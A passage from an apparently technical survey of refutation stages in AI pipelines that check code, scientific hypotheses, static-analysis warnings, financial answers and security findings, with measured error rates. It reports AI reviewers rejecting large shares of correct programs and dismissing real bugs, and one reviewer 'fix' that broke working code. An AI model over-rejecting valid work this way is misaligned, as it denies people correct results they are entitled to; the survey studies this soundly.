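A working counterexample also doesn't prove that the accompanying explanation is correct. Three competitive programmers audited 400 of ARBITER's explanations and found 83% correct. Where ARBITER had supplied a counterexample for a program that compiled, the counterexample worked for 72% of the correct explanations and 10% of the incorrect or empty ones. This link makes counterexamples a useful training signal, but a few programs fail for reasons the judge didn't identify.

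### Running the reviewer's own fix

A reviewer that rejects a program often proposes a corrected version. Jin and Chen, whose longest prompt led models to reject a lot of working code, used these corrections as evidence. If the corrected version behaves exactly like the original, the original didn't need correcting.

Their filter acts only when the reviewer rejects a program and supplies a fix. It runs both versions on the benchmark's own tests and on extra tests that GPT-4o writes from the task description. There are four possible outcomes:

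- Both versions pass and give the same outputs. The fix was unnecessary, so the filter changes the verdict to "correct".
- The original passes and the fix fails. The reviewer has broken a working program, so the filter again changes the verdict to "correct".
- The original fails and the fix passes. The rejection stands.
- Both versions fail. The extra tests may be wrong, so the filter goes back to the benchmark's tests and lets the reviewer try again up to twice. If that settles nothing, the rejection stands.

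The table shows the effect on the 164 correct and 164 buggy HumanEval programs. The last column gives the precision each pair of error rates would produce on a list in which 30% of the items are true.

| Reviewer | Correct programs rejected | Buggy programs accepted | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70.7% → 23.2% | 0% → 1.8% | 100% → 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 46.0% → 8.7% | 1.9% → 3.1% | 92% → 93% |
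| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.0% → 5.8% | 7.8% → 6.4% | 80% → 86% |
| Mistral Small | 50.0% → 16.5% | 3.7% → 5.5% | 85% → 87% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 82.3% → 27.4% | 4.9% → 6.1% | 61% → 84% |

With the filter, most of the wrongly rejected programs were accepted, and precision fell only for GPT-4o. Averaged over the five models, false rejections dropped from 54.8% to 16.3% on HumanEval and from 69.0% to 28.9% on MBPP. On QuixBugs they dropped from 51% to 24%, but four of the five models accepted one more of the 40 buggy programs. Jin and Chen attribute these extra acceptances to the benchmark's shallow tests.

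These results overstate what the filter would do in an ordinary code review, because the benchmark's tests are the same ones that define which programs are correct. A team that already had such tests could run them, accept every correct program and skip the model. The correct programs that the filter still rejected probably failed one of GPT-4o's extra tests, or came without a usable fix. The experiment shows how to turn a vague objection into a testable one, but the filter's value for a team with weak tests or none has not been measured.

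### Requiring evidence to keep a claim

The methods above keep a candidate unless the evidence goes against it. POPPER, a system for checking scientific hypotheses, leaves a candidate unvalidated unless it can refute the *null hypothesis*, the claim that the proposed effect doesn't exist. Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications*, named the system after Karl Popper, the philosopher who argued that science advances by trying to refute its claims.

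Suppose the candidate is "the gene ZAP70 regulates the production of interleukin-2", a signalling protein of the immune system. A design agent predicts something that should be true if the gene had no such role, for instance that its activity wouldn't rise and fall with that of genes linked to interleukin-2. This agent sees the names and descriptions of the available data tables but not the data, so it can't choose a test based on a result it already knows. A separate model discards tests that aren't relevant enough to the hypothesis. An execution agent then writes and runs the analysis and reports a *p-value*, the probability of a result at least this extreme if the null hypothesis were true.

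Running test after test until one gives a small p-value would validate almost anything. POPPER therefore converts each p-value into an *e-value*, a nonnegative number that averages at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. It works like the payout on a one-dollar bet against the null hypothesis at fair odds. If the null hypothesis is true, the chance of ending up with 10 dollars or more is at most 10%, since otherwise the average payout would exceed one dollar.

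Multiplying the e-values of successive tests corresponds to staking the whole payout of each bet on the next. The guarantee holds even if the agent chooses each test in light of the earlier results and stops at any point, as long as each new bet is fair given those results. POPPER declares the hypothesis validated once the product reaches 1/α, where α is the accepted risk of validating a false hypothesis. If α is 10%, the product must reach 10.

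The conversion formula is

*e* = *κp*^(*κ* − 1)

where *κ* is a fixed number between 0 and 1. The published ZAP70 example fits *κ* = 0.5, which makes *e* equal to 1/(2√*p*). A p-value below 0.25 then raises the product and a larger one lowers it. A single test can validate a hypothesis by itself only if *p* is 0.0025 or less, a much stricter standard than the usual 0.05.

| Test | *p* | *e* | Product |
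|---|---|---|---|
| Does the ZAP70 protein bind to proteins linked to interleukin-2? | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Does its activity vary with that of related genes across tissues? | 0.0088 | 5.33 | 2.67 |
| Do variants that change its activity also affect related genes? | no result | 0.5 | 1.33 |
| Do rare variants of the gene go with immune traits? | 0.00047 | 23.1 | 30.8 |

The analysis for the third test produced no p-value. The published product implies that POPPER treated it as a test that found nothing, which halved the running product. The fourth test raised the product above 10, so POPPER validated the hypothesis.

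To measure the errors, the researchers shuffled the columns of the data to remove any real relationship, then counted how often POPPER still validated a hypothesis. *Power* is the share of true hypotheses that POPPER validated. POPPER ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet with α set to 10%. DiscoveryBench contains 86 hypotheses from published research in several fields, and the other two sets each contain 20 true hypotheses about which genes regulate an immune signal.

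| Hypotheses | False ones validated | Power | False ones validated, no relevance check | Power, no relevance check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiscoveryBench | 10.3% | 63.8% | 13.4% | 61.0% |
| Interleukin-2 | 8.2% | 58.0% | 34.0% | 89.7% |
| Interferon-gamma | 8.5% | 59.1% | 30.0% | 71.7% |

POPPER controls only the risk of validating a false hypothesis. If a pipeline reported only validated hypotheses, *k* would be about 90%, as intended, but *f*, which the method does not limit, would be between 36% and 42%. Precision would also depend on the share of candidates that were true. With the DiscoveryBench rates, 73% of the reported hypotheses would be true if 30% of the candidates were, but only 25% if 5% were.

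Nine computational biologists who attempted the interleukin-2 task had error rates similar to the agent's and took almost ten times as long. The high *f* may therefore be due as much to how little could be proved from the data as to any fault in the agent.

The mathematical guarantee also depends on the model. With Claude 3.5 Haiku instead of Sonnet, POPPER validated 78% of the false interleukin-2 hypotheses, nearly eight times the promised maximum. The theorem assumes that every p-value is valid and that every test follows from the null hypothesis, and a weak model can violate both assumptions. Shuffled data is also an easy test, because in real data two variables may vary together through a common cause, and even a perfectly executed test could then validate a false claim about what regulates what.

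### Tests that miss the point

The relevance check matters because a test can produce a clear result that is irrelevant to the hypothesis. Without the check, POPPER validated about a third of the false hypotheses about genes. When Huang and colleagues analysed POPPER's failures, the most common causes were misread p-values (36%) and tests too weak to reveal anything (28%). Another 17% came from tests whose result didn't bear on the hypothesis in the required way. The model that checked relevance was somewhat more lenient than human raters, passing 85% of a sample of proposed tests while they passed 77%.

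*CodeHacker* (2026) starts from the problem that test suites for programs more often let real failures through. Its agent attacks programs that pass a smaller local test set but fail the official one.

Official tests can also miss bugs. One USACO program with a perfect official score used zero to mean "no minimum has been set", although zero was also a legal minimum. ARBITER found this bug and produced a 14-byte input that made the program fail. If the official tests had been treated as final, a pipeline would have reported a false finding, and a benchmark would have counted ARBITER's correct rejection as a mistake. Deng and colleagues avoided this by relabelling any program that failed on a verified counterexample.

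Many claims have no decisive test. For example, a single run can't establish whether a design will be hard to maintain, why a company changed its policy, or whether an attacker could exploit a flaw that appears only under rare timing. Such claims survive when the refuter has the burden of proof and are rejected when the claimant has it.

Suppose 30 of 100 candidates are true and only 60% of the candidates, true and false alike, can be tested. If the pipeline rejects a candidate only when it finds a working counterexample, and does so at GPT-5.5's success rate on the harder USACO problems, it keeps all 30 true findings but also 31 false ones, for a precision of 49%. If it keeps only candidates that a test supports, with POPPER's DiscoveryBench error rates, precision is still 73%, but only 11 or 12 of the 30 true findings reach the report. The pipeline could instead report untestable claims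 separately and label them as untested, much as Agarwal's pipeline flags candidates that lack a test result. A person would then decide on them, which is sensible if the list is short enough to read.

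## Comparisons with and without the stage on labelled findings

With labelled findings, a team can count how many false findings a filter removes and how many true ones it also removes. Five studies from 2026 allow this count on material close to what real pipelines produce.

Two of them filter warnings from static-analysis tools, which scan code without running it and raise many false alarms. *Sifting the Noise* (Xiong and Zhang, January 2026) uses AI agents to check warnings about Java and C/C++ code. *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (Du, Feng and colleagues, January 2026) uses warnings from the Chinese technology company Tencent. *FinVerify* (Guan, Chen and colleagues, autumn 2026) checks answers to financial questions, and *MEVINCE* (She, Liu and colleagues, autumn 2026) checks the attack techniques a model identified in malware reports. *SkillFusion* (Huang,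 Zhao and colleagues, 2026) looks for conflicts between sets of instructions for agents.

The table treats every withheld finding as a kill. Some counts were calculated from published percentages, so they may be off by one or two.

| Findings | Filter | Precision | False findings removed | True findings lost | True lost per 100 false removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xiong and Zhang, Java test programs | SWE-agent, Claude Sonnet 4 | 52% → 93% | 1,220 of 1,303 | 314 of 1,411 | 26 |
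| Xiong and Zhang, real Java projects | OpenHands, GPT-5 | 38% → 75% | 28 of 30 | 12 of 18 | 43 |
| Xiong and Zhang, real Java projects | OpenHands, Claude Sonnet 4 | 38% → 63% | 21 of 31 | 2 of 19 | 10 |
| Xiong and Zhang, C/C++ projects | SWE-agent, Claude Sonnet 4 | 56% → 96% | 21 of 22 | 1 of 28 | 5 |
| Du and colleagues, Tencent | Claude Opus 4, basic prompt | 24% → 26% | 85 of 328 | 18 of 105 | 21 |
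| Du and colleagues, Tencent | Claude Opus 4 with program analysis | 24% → 83% | 309 of 328 | 13 of 105 | 4 |
| Guan and colleagues, financial answers | Plain judge | 47% → 56% | 70 of 190 | 12 of 167 | 17 |
| Guan and colleagues, financial answers | FinVerify | 47% → 77% | 169 of 190 | 98 of 167 | 58 |
| She and colleagues, malware techniques | Rule-based check | 37% → 38% | 25 | 3 | 12 |
| Huang and colleagues, instruction conflicts | Re-judging 61% of pairs instead of 20% | 83% → 86% | 2 of 10 | 0 of 49 | 0 |

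Every filter raised precision, but the number of true findings removed per 100 false ones varied greatly. A filter that removes 4 true findings per 100 false ones is worth having unless a missed finding is more than about 24 times as bad as a false report. If it removes 58, the limit drops to 1.7 times.

Only SkillFusion told a model to be sceptical of an earlier verdict. Xiong and Zhang's prompt asked whether each warning was real or false, and the last check in both FinVerify and MEvince is ordinary program code. The table therefore shows the effect of filtering in general and can't show whether telling a model to be sceptical works better than asking it a neutral question.

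### Warnings about Java and C/C++ code

One of the Java test programs stores user input in a lookup table under one key. It then reads a harmless fixed value from another key and puts that value into a system command. Two scanners don't track the keys separately, so they falsely warn that a user could control the command. A person can see the mistake at once, and Xiong and Zhang wanted to know whether an AI agent could too.

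The program belongs to the OWASP Benchmark, a set of 2,740 small Java programs, of which 1,415 contain a planted flaw. Four scanners together raised false warnings on 1,303 of the 1,325 harmless programs. The researchers combined three agent frameworks (software that lets a model open files and run commands) with three models, and gave each model a single plain prompt as well. The best combination, SWE-agent with Claude Sonnet 4, left false warnings on 6.3% of the harmless programs but also dismissed 22% of the real flaws.

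Roughly 289 of the 314 lost flaws involved weak encryption, weak hashing, trust-boundary violations or insecure cookies. The agent dismissed about 77% of the real flaws in these four categories, but only about 1% across five kinds of injection flaw, in which an attacker's input ends up as part of a command, query or web page. Many of the surviving false warnings also concerned encryption and cookies, so a different threshold would not solve the problem. Xiong and Zhang suggest that the agent sometimes treated real flaws as mere departures from best practice. If so, it again confused whether a defect exists with whether it is dangerous.

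The researchers measured lost flaws for only this combination. The other 11 results on the OWASP programs cover only false warnings, with no control set of true ones, so a filter that rejected every warning would have ranked first.

This gap affects the researchers' account of DeepSeek Chat, which seemed to do worse as an agent. With a plain prompt, it left false warnings on 11.2% of harmless programs, compared with 13.1% under SWE-agent. The researchers examined 145 programs that the plain prompt got right and the agent got wrong. All 145 were harmless, and they concluded that the agent had drifted from checking the warning to looking for other flaws. The agent's explanations do show this. But the comparison covered 1,303 runs, exactly the number of false warnings, so it apparently included no real flaws that the plain prompt could have wrongly dismissed.

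In a sample of 50 warnings from real Java projects, DeepSeek dismissed 11 of the 19 true warnings with the plain prompt and two under SWE-agent. This suggests that the plain prompt made it reject warnings too readily.

In the same sample, GPT-5 under OpenHands identified 93.3% of the false warnings, the highest rate of any combination. That rate is misleading because the model also dismissed 12 of the 18 real warnings. Claude Sonnet 4 under the same framework identified fewer false warnings but dismissed only two real ones. The paper reports 70% precision for the GPT-5 run because it defines precision as the share of dismissed warnings that were false. One researcher labelled most of the sample alone, so some labels may be wrong, though probably not enough to explain so large a difference.

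The C/C++ result is the best of the three. It covers 50 warnings from five projects, in versions whose flaws were fixed 10 to 12 months after Claude Sonnet 4's training data ended, so the model can't have memorised the fixes. SWE-agent removed 21 of 22 false warnings and wrongly removed one of 28 true ones. With only 28 true warnings, the actual rate of such losses could be as high as about 18%. Two people labelled this sample and at first disagreed on seven warnings, more than the agent's two errors.

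### Warnings at Tencent

Du and colleagues used 433 warnings about Tencent's advertising software, 105 of which were real bugs. The warnings covered null pointers, out-of-bounds access and division by zero. Tencent's developers had already reviewed each one in two rounds, spending 10 to 20 minutes per warning.

Filtering with a basic prompt raised precision only slightly, from 24% to between 26% and 29% across four models. Claude Opus 4 filtered out about a quarter of the false warnings, but also a sixth of the real bugs.

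The best method, LLM4PFA, gives the model a narrower question. Program analysis first extracts the conditions that must hold along the path from the source of a bad value to the line where it would do damage. The model then examines the surrounding code to determine whether those conditions can all hold at once. If they can't, the warning is false. With Claude Opus 4, this removed 94% of the false warnings and lost fewer real bugs than the basic prompt. By the signal-detection formulas, *d′* rose from about 0.3 to 2.7, so nearly all of the improvement was in discrimination. Some of the researchers had developed LLM4PFA, but careful tuning is unlikely to explain so large a gap.

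The models differed mostly in how readily they dismissed warnings. GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4 each judged 401 of the 433 warnings correctly, but GPT-4o let through six false warnings and dismissed 26 real bugs, while Claude let through 19 and dismissed 13. Someone choosing by precision would pick GPT-4o (93% against 83%) and miss twice as many bugs. Accuracy can mislead even more. LineVul, an older detector that Du and colleagues included for comparison, dismissed all 433 warnings and was 76% accurate because most of them were false.

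With Claude, the filter would have saved roughly 50 to 100 hours of review, or four to eight hours for each bug it lost. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the severity of those bugs, which the study doesn't report.

The sample was also cleaner than Tencent's usual warnings, because the researchers left out warnings with incomplete code or missing context. With those included, more than 90% were false. If the filter's error rates stayed the same on a list where 10% of the warnings were true, precision would be about 63% instead of 83%. The error rates would probably get worse, because the model needs the missing context.

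### Financial answers

FinVerify checks numerical answers against company filings. Claude Haiku 4.5 extracts the figures behind an answer, with a quotation for each. Program code then discards any quotation that isn't in the evidence and runs up to five kinds of check: whether the information was available at the relevant date, the source supports the figures, the figures are comparable, the arithmetic is right, and the answer uses the correct financial definition. FinVerify rejects an answer if a check proves a violation, abstains if it lacks the evidence to decide, and accepts only if every applicable check passes.

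One candidate answer gave Texas Instruments' current assets as $8,946 million. Its components added up correctly and all appeared in the filing excerpt. But the company's filed formula has five components, and the answer left out $4,804 million of inventory. FinVerify calculated a total of $13,750 million and rejected the answer. A refuter that only checked the addition would have accepted it.

The main test used 357 answers that agents had given to complex questions, 190 of them wrong. FinVerify accepted 21 of the wrong answers, while a plain judge, also running on Claude Haiku 4.5, accepted 120. But FinVerify accepted only 69 (41%) of the 167 right answers, compared with 93% for the judge. It rejected 65 right answers, compared with the judge's 12, and the other 33 must be among the 67 answers on which it abstained.

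Guan and colleagues report an accuracy of 70.3% for FinVerify and 62.9% for the judge, excluding abstentions. Over all 357 candidates, however, FinVerify gave the right verdict on 204 and the judge on 224. If abstentions count as kills, *d′* is about 1.0 for FinVerify and 1.1 for the judge, while *c* is −0.7 and 0.9, respectively. On this set, FinVerify was therefore a much stricter filter than the judge but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

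This result is surprising because the test favoured FinVerify in two ways. The researchers had drawn its five error categories from the same 190 wrong answers, and FinVerify had access to filing tables that the judge didn't. They didn't analyse the false rejections in detail. One possible cause is that many questions had several parts, and FinVerify treated a missing part as a violation even if the dataset had marked the answer as right.

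The judge was no more consistent, rejecting 7% of the right answers in this test and between 49% and 69% in four others. It read the agent's full working in this test, but only the question, the evidence and the answer in the others. The working may have made it more lenient, whereas the restaurant auditors became stricter when they read a detailed account. But the questions also differed between tests, so the cause is uncertain.

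### Why some filters cost less

FinVerify's other tests help separate the effect of starting precision from that of evidence. The next table covers all five tests and excludes answers without a number.

| Test | Extra evidence for FinVerify | Precision | Wrong answers withheld | Right answers withheld | Right withheld per 100 wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XBRLFiling | Filed figures and formulas | 83.9% → 99.8% | 95 of 96 | 17 of 501 | 18 |
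| Agent Finance Reasoning | Filing tables | 46.8% → 76.7% | 169 of 190 | 98 of 167 | 58 |
| FinanceBench-67 | Full filings | 67.2% → 87.9% | 18 of 22 | 16 of 45 | 89 |
| FinQA | None | 83.9% → 89.0% | 44 of 93 | 86 of 483 | 195 |
| TAT-QA | None | 90.9% → 92.1% | 11 of 54 | 40 of 541 | 364 |

Answers from the same model started at the same precision on XBRLFiling and FinQA, but the price was about eleven times as high on FinQA. The XBRLFiling answers are subtotals that companies have filed, so the program can recalculate them from official figures, while on FinQA it has only a passage and a table. The obvious explanation is that XBRLFiling allows a decisive check, though the questions also differ.

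The number of real bugs lost per false warning removed also rises with starting precision. At Tencent, where 24% of the warnings were real, Claude Opus 4 with program analysis lost four real bugs per 100 false warnings removed. At the same error rates, it would lose about 118 per 100 on a list where 90% of the warnings were real, so a team can't apply a published ratio to its own list without adjusting it.

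Evidence helps only if the model uses it. In the C/C++ test, SWE-agent found 21 of the 22 false warnings, while a model given a single plain prompt found eight. Xiong and Zhang then added the files the agent had opened to the plain prompt, and the model still found only eight. The agent's advantage seems to come from using each finding to decide what to look for next. For instance, it judged a warning about an unused variable by searching for later uses of that variable.

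#### When the filter can't decide

The same experiment shows the value of letting the agent abstain. When Xiong and Zhang stopped it from opening other files, 26 of its correct verdicts changed to "unknown", but it dismissed no real warnings.

The trade-off between precision and the number of right answers reported then depends on how the pipeline handles an "unknown". FinVerify's 67 abstentions on the complex questions contained 33 right answers and 34 wrong ones, so withholding them all was close to deleting answers at random. Reporting them all would have raised the number of right answers from 69 to 102 but lowered precision from 77% to 65%. If a person had checked the 67 and made no mistakes, the report would have contained the same 102 right answers with a precision of 83%. For a team that can do those checks, this is the best of the three options.

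A technical failure can also leave a candidate without a verdict. *QASecClaw* (2026) describes another filter for scanner warnings, which keeps the whole batch if the model call fails, times out or returns a malformed reply. A mandatory stage that discarded the batch instead would delete real flaws whenever the model's server was down.

The MEvince check is lenient in a different way, since it removes very little. GPT-4o first matches behaviour in malware reports to techniques in ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attack methods, and may accept, reject or abstain. A program then checks whether each accepted technique has enough support in the report. In one case, GPT-4o accepted "exfiltration over an alternative protocol" because a report mentioned data theft. The report didn't specify the protocol, so the program found no specific match with the catalogue entry and removed the technique.

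Over 55 reports, this last step removed a net 25 false assignments and only three true ones, about 6% of the total, but precision rose by less than two points. This may be partly because GPT-4o had already rejected the easy cases. The labels come from the catalogue, which doesn't list everything each program does. She and colleagues warn that an assignment missing from it isn't necessarily wrong, so some of the 25 "false" assignments may have been true.

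Correcting faulty claims can preserve more of a response than deleting them. *Phantom Merge* (Zhu, Guo and Dong, 2026) studied agents that choose one item but describe it with unsupported details, such as a feature of a different product. On a shopping task, the researchers applied several remedies to the same flagged claims. Deleting the claims and correcting them from the chosen product's data both left errors in 5.3% of responses, but correction kept 59% of the original number of claims, while deletion kept 36%. On a telecom task, where the agent's records often contained no supported replacement, deletion removed far more errors than correction. The true error rates may be higher than reported, because the researchers graded the corrected responses with their own detector and only spot-checked the results by hand.

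### Every candidate or only the doubtful ones

SkillFusion re-checks only its doubtful verdicts, and its threshold experiment comes closest to testing selective against universal checking. The system merges instruction files written for agents by different people, so it must find conflicting instructions. One file might recommend a particular spreadsheet library while another allows only standard tools. DeepSeek-V3.2 classifies each pair and gives a confidence score. If the score is below a threshold, a second call reviews the verdict under a sceptical prompt.

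Huang and colleagues tried three thresholds on the same 1,184 pairs. They measured errors on a separate set of 300 pairs that people had labelled, 60 of them incompatible.

| Confidence threshold | Pairs re-judged | Labels changed | Real conflicts found | False conflicts reported | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 19.6% | 45 | 49 | 10 | 1.00 |
| 0.65 | 34.8% | 84 | 50 | 9 | 1.13 |
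| 0.80 | 61.3% | 126 | 49 | 8 | 1.36 |

Tripling the share of re-judged pairs raised the cost by 36% and removed two false conflicts, a difference that could easily be chance. The success rates of agents using the merged instructions differed by at most 0.6 percentage points across the three settings.

The design limited what the second call could change, which weakens this result as an argument for selective checking. The second call was given the first verdict, and when the two disagreed, its verdict replaced the first only if its confidence was at least 0.15 higher. It could never overturn a first verdict of "hard conflict" made with a confidence of 0.6 or more. Raising the threshold from 0.65 to 0.80 added 314 pairs to the review, but any that the first call had labelled as hard conflicts were therefore certain to keep that label. Huang and colleagues also didn't test a version that re-judged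 no pairs or one that re-judged all of them, so the experiment can't show what the sceptical call adds.

The model's confidence only roughly predicted whether a second call would change a label. The second call changed about 19% of the labels in the least confident group, 22% in the next and 13% in the most confident group it reviewed. A stage that skips labels the model is confident in could therefore miss quite a few mistakes.

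Skipping candidates also saves little money compared with the cost of human review. SWE-agent with Claude Sonnet 4 cost about 15 cents per warning, and LLM4PFA with Claude Opus 4 about 12 cents, compared with 10 to 20 minutes of a developer's time. The loss of true findings is a stronger reason to be selective, and a pipeline can limit that loss while still checking everything by restricting what the check may delete.

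Suppose the agent could dismiss warnings in every category except the four where it lost most of the real flaws, and a person reviewed the warnings in those four. Based on the OWASP results, the agent would then lose about 25 real flaws instead of 314. About 300 or more false warnings would remain instead of 83, and precision would be about 80% instead of 93%. That is roughly one extra false warning for each real flaw saved. The estimate is somewhat optimistic because it uses the same results to choose the four categories and to calculate the effect of excluding them.

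## Reports from pipelines in real use

Security teams now run refutation stages on thousands of candidates, many more than any of the labelled tests covered. They rarely know which candidates were true, so most of their reports describe the design in detail and say how many candidates were rejected, but give no error rates.

*Refute-or-Promote*, published in April 2026, is the fullest of these reports. Agarwal worked alone and spent about $250 on a model subscription. Over 31 days, Agarwal ran a pipeline built mainly on Claude models against seven targets, including security libraries, major compilers and the text of the C++ standard.

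### Four stages of attack

Research agents first collect past vulnerabilities in the target and in similar software, and note which parts of the code have changed most in the past year. Three or more hunters then search separate parts of the code, and each must explain why its own candidate might not be exploitable. The candidates then go through four stages:

1. In Stage A, one agent argues that the candidate is a vulnerability and two argue that it isn't. The two attackers see only the claim. The candidate survives if neither attacker produces a refutation grounded in the code and the advocate makes a plausible case.
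2. Stage B uses two advocates and three attackers. One attacker sees the full analysis so far, another sees only the claim, and the third, which runs on a stronger model, sees a selective summary.
3. Stage C is a practical test. Agents then attack the severity rating of whatever passes, and they lowered it in eight of nine measured cases.
4. In Stage D, a model from a different developer gets a short summary and criticises the finding independently. If it refutes only part of the claim, the candidate goes back to an earlier stage.

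An orchestrating agent decides what moves forward. A person reviews the final findings and can reverse a kill.

Stage A applies the any-kill rule but requires objections to be based on the code. The advocate is meant to protect true findings. Under the stated rule, though, it can't prevent the rejection of a candidate that an attacker has refuted, and a weak argument from the advocate is enough to get a candidate rejected. The advocate helps only if the orchestrator uses its argument when deciding whether a refutation holds.

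The pipeline rejected about 135 of roughly 171 security candidates, or 79%. Agarwal estimates that Stage A removed 63% of them and Stage B removed 42% of the rest. That would leave about 37, close to the 36 or so that survived the whole pipeline, yet Stage D supposedly rejected about five more. The figures are inconsistent because some campaigns added new candidates partway through, and because one person attributed the rejections to stages afterwards. A smaller but more reliable count comes from the campaigns on lcms2, a colour-management library, and wolfSSL, an encryption library, which used the finished procedure. The pipeline rejected 25 of 30 candidates in those campaigns.

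The refutation stage rejected far fewer candidates in the C++ standard, where about 20 of 23 were upheld. Most of these were editorial mistakes, which are easier to confirm than vulnerabilities.

### Unanimous and wrong

The worst failure came before practical tests were required. Agarwal had deployed more than 80 agents on OpenSSL, and ten of them, including an arbiter running on a stronger model, reviewed one candidate flaw and all confirmed it. OpenSSL supposedly responded differently to tampered messages depending on whether their padding (filler added before encryption) was valid, which can help an attacker decrypt a message.

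An agent in a fresh session then compiled the library and ran three test cases. The two that used a wrong key returned identical values, so an attacker would have seen no difference. All the reviewers had relied on an assumption that holds for the original message but not for altered ones. This failure led Agarwal to make the practical test mandatory.

In the lcms2 campaign, the reviewers made the opposite mistake. They unanimously killed a real bug with the verdict "DO NOT FILE", because the smallest file that would trigger it was 174 megabytes and they saw no plausible way for an attacker to deliver one. Another agent, with the different task of looking for other inputs that would trigger the bug, found one of 4.8 kilobytes. Agarwal reversed the kill, and the bug became CVE-2026-41254. (A CVE number is a public identifier for a known vulnerability.)

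The reviewers had mistaken the smallest trigger they knew of for the smallest possible one, though they had not denied that the defect existed. The finding survived because someone asked a different question about it. More reviewers judging the same file could easily have repeated the mistake.

Agarwal concludes that unanimity should not raise confidence by itself, since models tend to make correlated errors. In a third case, three agents working on wolfSSL misread a specification in the same way, and a stronger model in a fresh session corrected them. These cases show that unanimous verdicts can be wrong, but not how often, because the paper doesn't count the unanimous verdicts that were right.

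A practical test can also mislead. One test in the wolfSSL campaign seemed to confirm a leak but had detected a value it had calculated itself. Agarwal then added a rule that a test must measure the target's behaviour, not its own.

The study can't show which parts of the pipeline matter, because Agarwal ran no ablation (a repeat with one part removed) and changed the procedure during the campaign. The first OpenSSL campaign used more than 80 agents and produced no CVEs, while a campaign on the file-system library libfuse used about 15 and produced two. However, the libraries differ, and Agarwal was learning throughout. No one else has replicated the results, and the study did not measure recall.

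### VulnHunter and the stated rate of false findings

Capital One released VulnHunter on July 16, 2026. The tool starts from places an attacker can reach, such as file uploads, and follows the data forward to dangerous operations. The instructions for VulnHunter's refuter are public, and Schmalbach describes them in *Capital One's Security Agent Tries to Disprove Its Own Findings*.

The refuter must list every candidate and give a verdict on each, and silently omitting one counts as a failure. It must cite the file and line that disprove a candidate before dismissing it as false, and check every caller of the suspect code before downgrading a finding. Candidates that survive go on to reproduction, which calls for a working test and a proposed fix.

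A refuter can follow the evidence rule and still be wrong. In the invented image library at the start, it could have cited the line that checks `length` and still dismissed a real bug, because negative values pass that check. A person reading the cited line would have a good chance of noticing this, so the rule may be more useful for auditing dismissals than for preventing wrong ones.

Capital One's *Announcing VulnHunter* describes a somewhat different standard, in which the tool discards findings that rely on unsupported assumptions. If the refuter can neither confirm an assumption nor find a line that contradicts it, this standard favours discarding the finding, while the evidence rule favours keeping it. This probably happens with many candidates, so the choice of standard could affect *f* more than the rest of the prompt does.

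The refuter's instructions also include the claim that about 50% of past candidates were false. Schmalbach found no sample or measurement behind this number and treats it as a calibration instruction. Because the number isn't evidence about any particular candidate, it should mainly shift the refuter's threshold for rejecting one.

Signal detection theory gives an idea of how large the effect could be. Suppose a refuter with a *d′* of 2.12 sets its threshold to make as few mistakes as possible, given the share of false candidates stated in the prompt. If the stated share is half, it would kill 86% of false findings (*k*) and 14% of true ones (*f*). On a list of 100 candidates of which only ten are false, it would then kill about nine false findings and 13 true ones. With the correct share in the prompt, it would kill about five false findings and fewer than two true ones.

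Language models may not adjust so predictably. A model could ignore the number, or treat it as a quota and look for reasons to reject about half of any list. Blunt instructions about strictness had unpredictable effects in Mazaheri and Mazaheri's experiments, and neither Capital One nor Schmalbach reports a comparison with the sentence removed. A team could easily make that comparison by running the same candidates with a stated rate of 50%, 10% and none. The number also needs updating whenever the hunters improve.

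### Where other pipelines put the refuter

Four other companies have described similar pipelines:

- Cloudflare scans its own code with the system in Cloudflare's *Build your own vulnerability harness* (2026).
- Dragos, which makes security software for industrial control systems, searched its products with Anthropic's Mythos Preview model, as told in Dragos' *Refuted by Default*.
- Google published a set of instructions for coding agents, Google's *Mantis Skills*. According to InfoQ's *Google Mantis* (2026), the company built it to reduce false and hallucinated findings.
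- Anthropic introduced Claude Code Security, now called Claude Security, in Anthropic's *Making frontier cybersecurity capabilities available to defenders* (2026).

| Pipeline | Where refutation comes | What can drop a finding | Published figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agarwal | Before and after a practical test | A refutation based on the code, a failed test, or another developer's model | About 79% of 171 killed |
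| Capital One | After the search, before reproduction | A verdict with file-and-line evidence | No error rates |
| Cloudflare | After the search, with a second model judging the survivors | A disproof, a missing test, or a reference to a file that doesn't exist | 58% of 20,799 survived |
| Dragos | Before a practical test and again after it | A panel vote, a failed test, or a final critic | About 79% of 2,094 refuted |
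| Google | Two reviews before reproduction | A review for validity, then one for relevance in production | None |
| Anthropic | Before an analyst sees the finding | A re-examination by Claude | No error rates |

A refuter that runs before the test can delete a true finding that the test would have confirmed. Google runs two such reviews before the test. The first, which Google's *mantis-review* (2026) describes as an independent validator, checks findings against the source code, and the second removes issues that wouldn't matter in production. This avoids testing weak candidates, but whether some true findings survive depends on the model's reasoning alone.

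Dragos also refutes before testing, but findings that come with a reproducible crash skip the panel because the crash is enough evidence. The search that produced mostly crashes had the best yield of the project.

For everything else, the Dragos refuter gets only a file, a line and a guess at the severity, and it refutes by default when uncertain. Dragos credits this design with improving the results more than everything else combined, but doesn't compare it with another design. The refuter does have some context, because an earlier stage writes a description of each system, including its existing defences, so that refuters needn't rediscover them. Before the company added this description, one refuter might find a defence that another missed, and similar claims got different verdicts.

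A shared description makes verdicts more consistent, but not necessarily correct. If the description lists a defence that doesn't work, every refuter that relies on it can reject the same true finding.

Anthropic's plugin version of Claude Security also challenges every finding, and ordinary program code counts the verdicts. According to the developer nikiforovall (2026), three verifiers examine each candidate. One checks whether an attacker can reach the code, one what damage would follow, and one what defences exist. At least two must vote to keep the finding. If any of the three votes is missing, the plugin doesn't keep the finding but logs its identifier. At the highest effort setting, a finding with only two votes goes to a new panel, and another agent then tries to refute every remaining finding.

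Having verifiers check a finding from different angles should make their errors less alike, but a majority vote can then override the one verifier that finds a decisive flaw. For example, if an attacker can't reach the code, the finding is invalid regardless of the potential damage, but the verifier that notices this may still be outvoted two to one. Sending split votes to a second panel partly solves the problem, but adds another chance to reject true findings.

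nikiforovall recommends telling refuters explicitly that killing a real finding because of an imagined defence is as much a failure as inventing a finding. None of the published accounts measures whether such a warning lowers *f*.

### When the test itself fails

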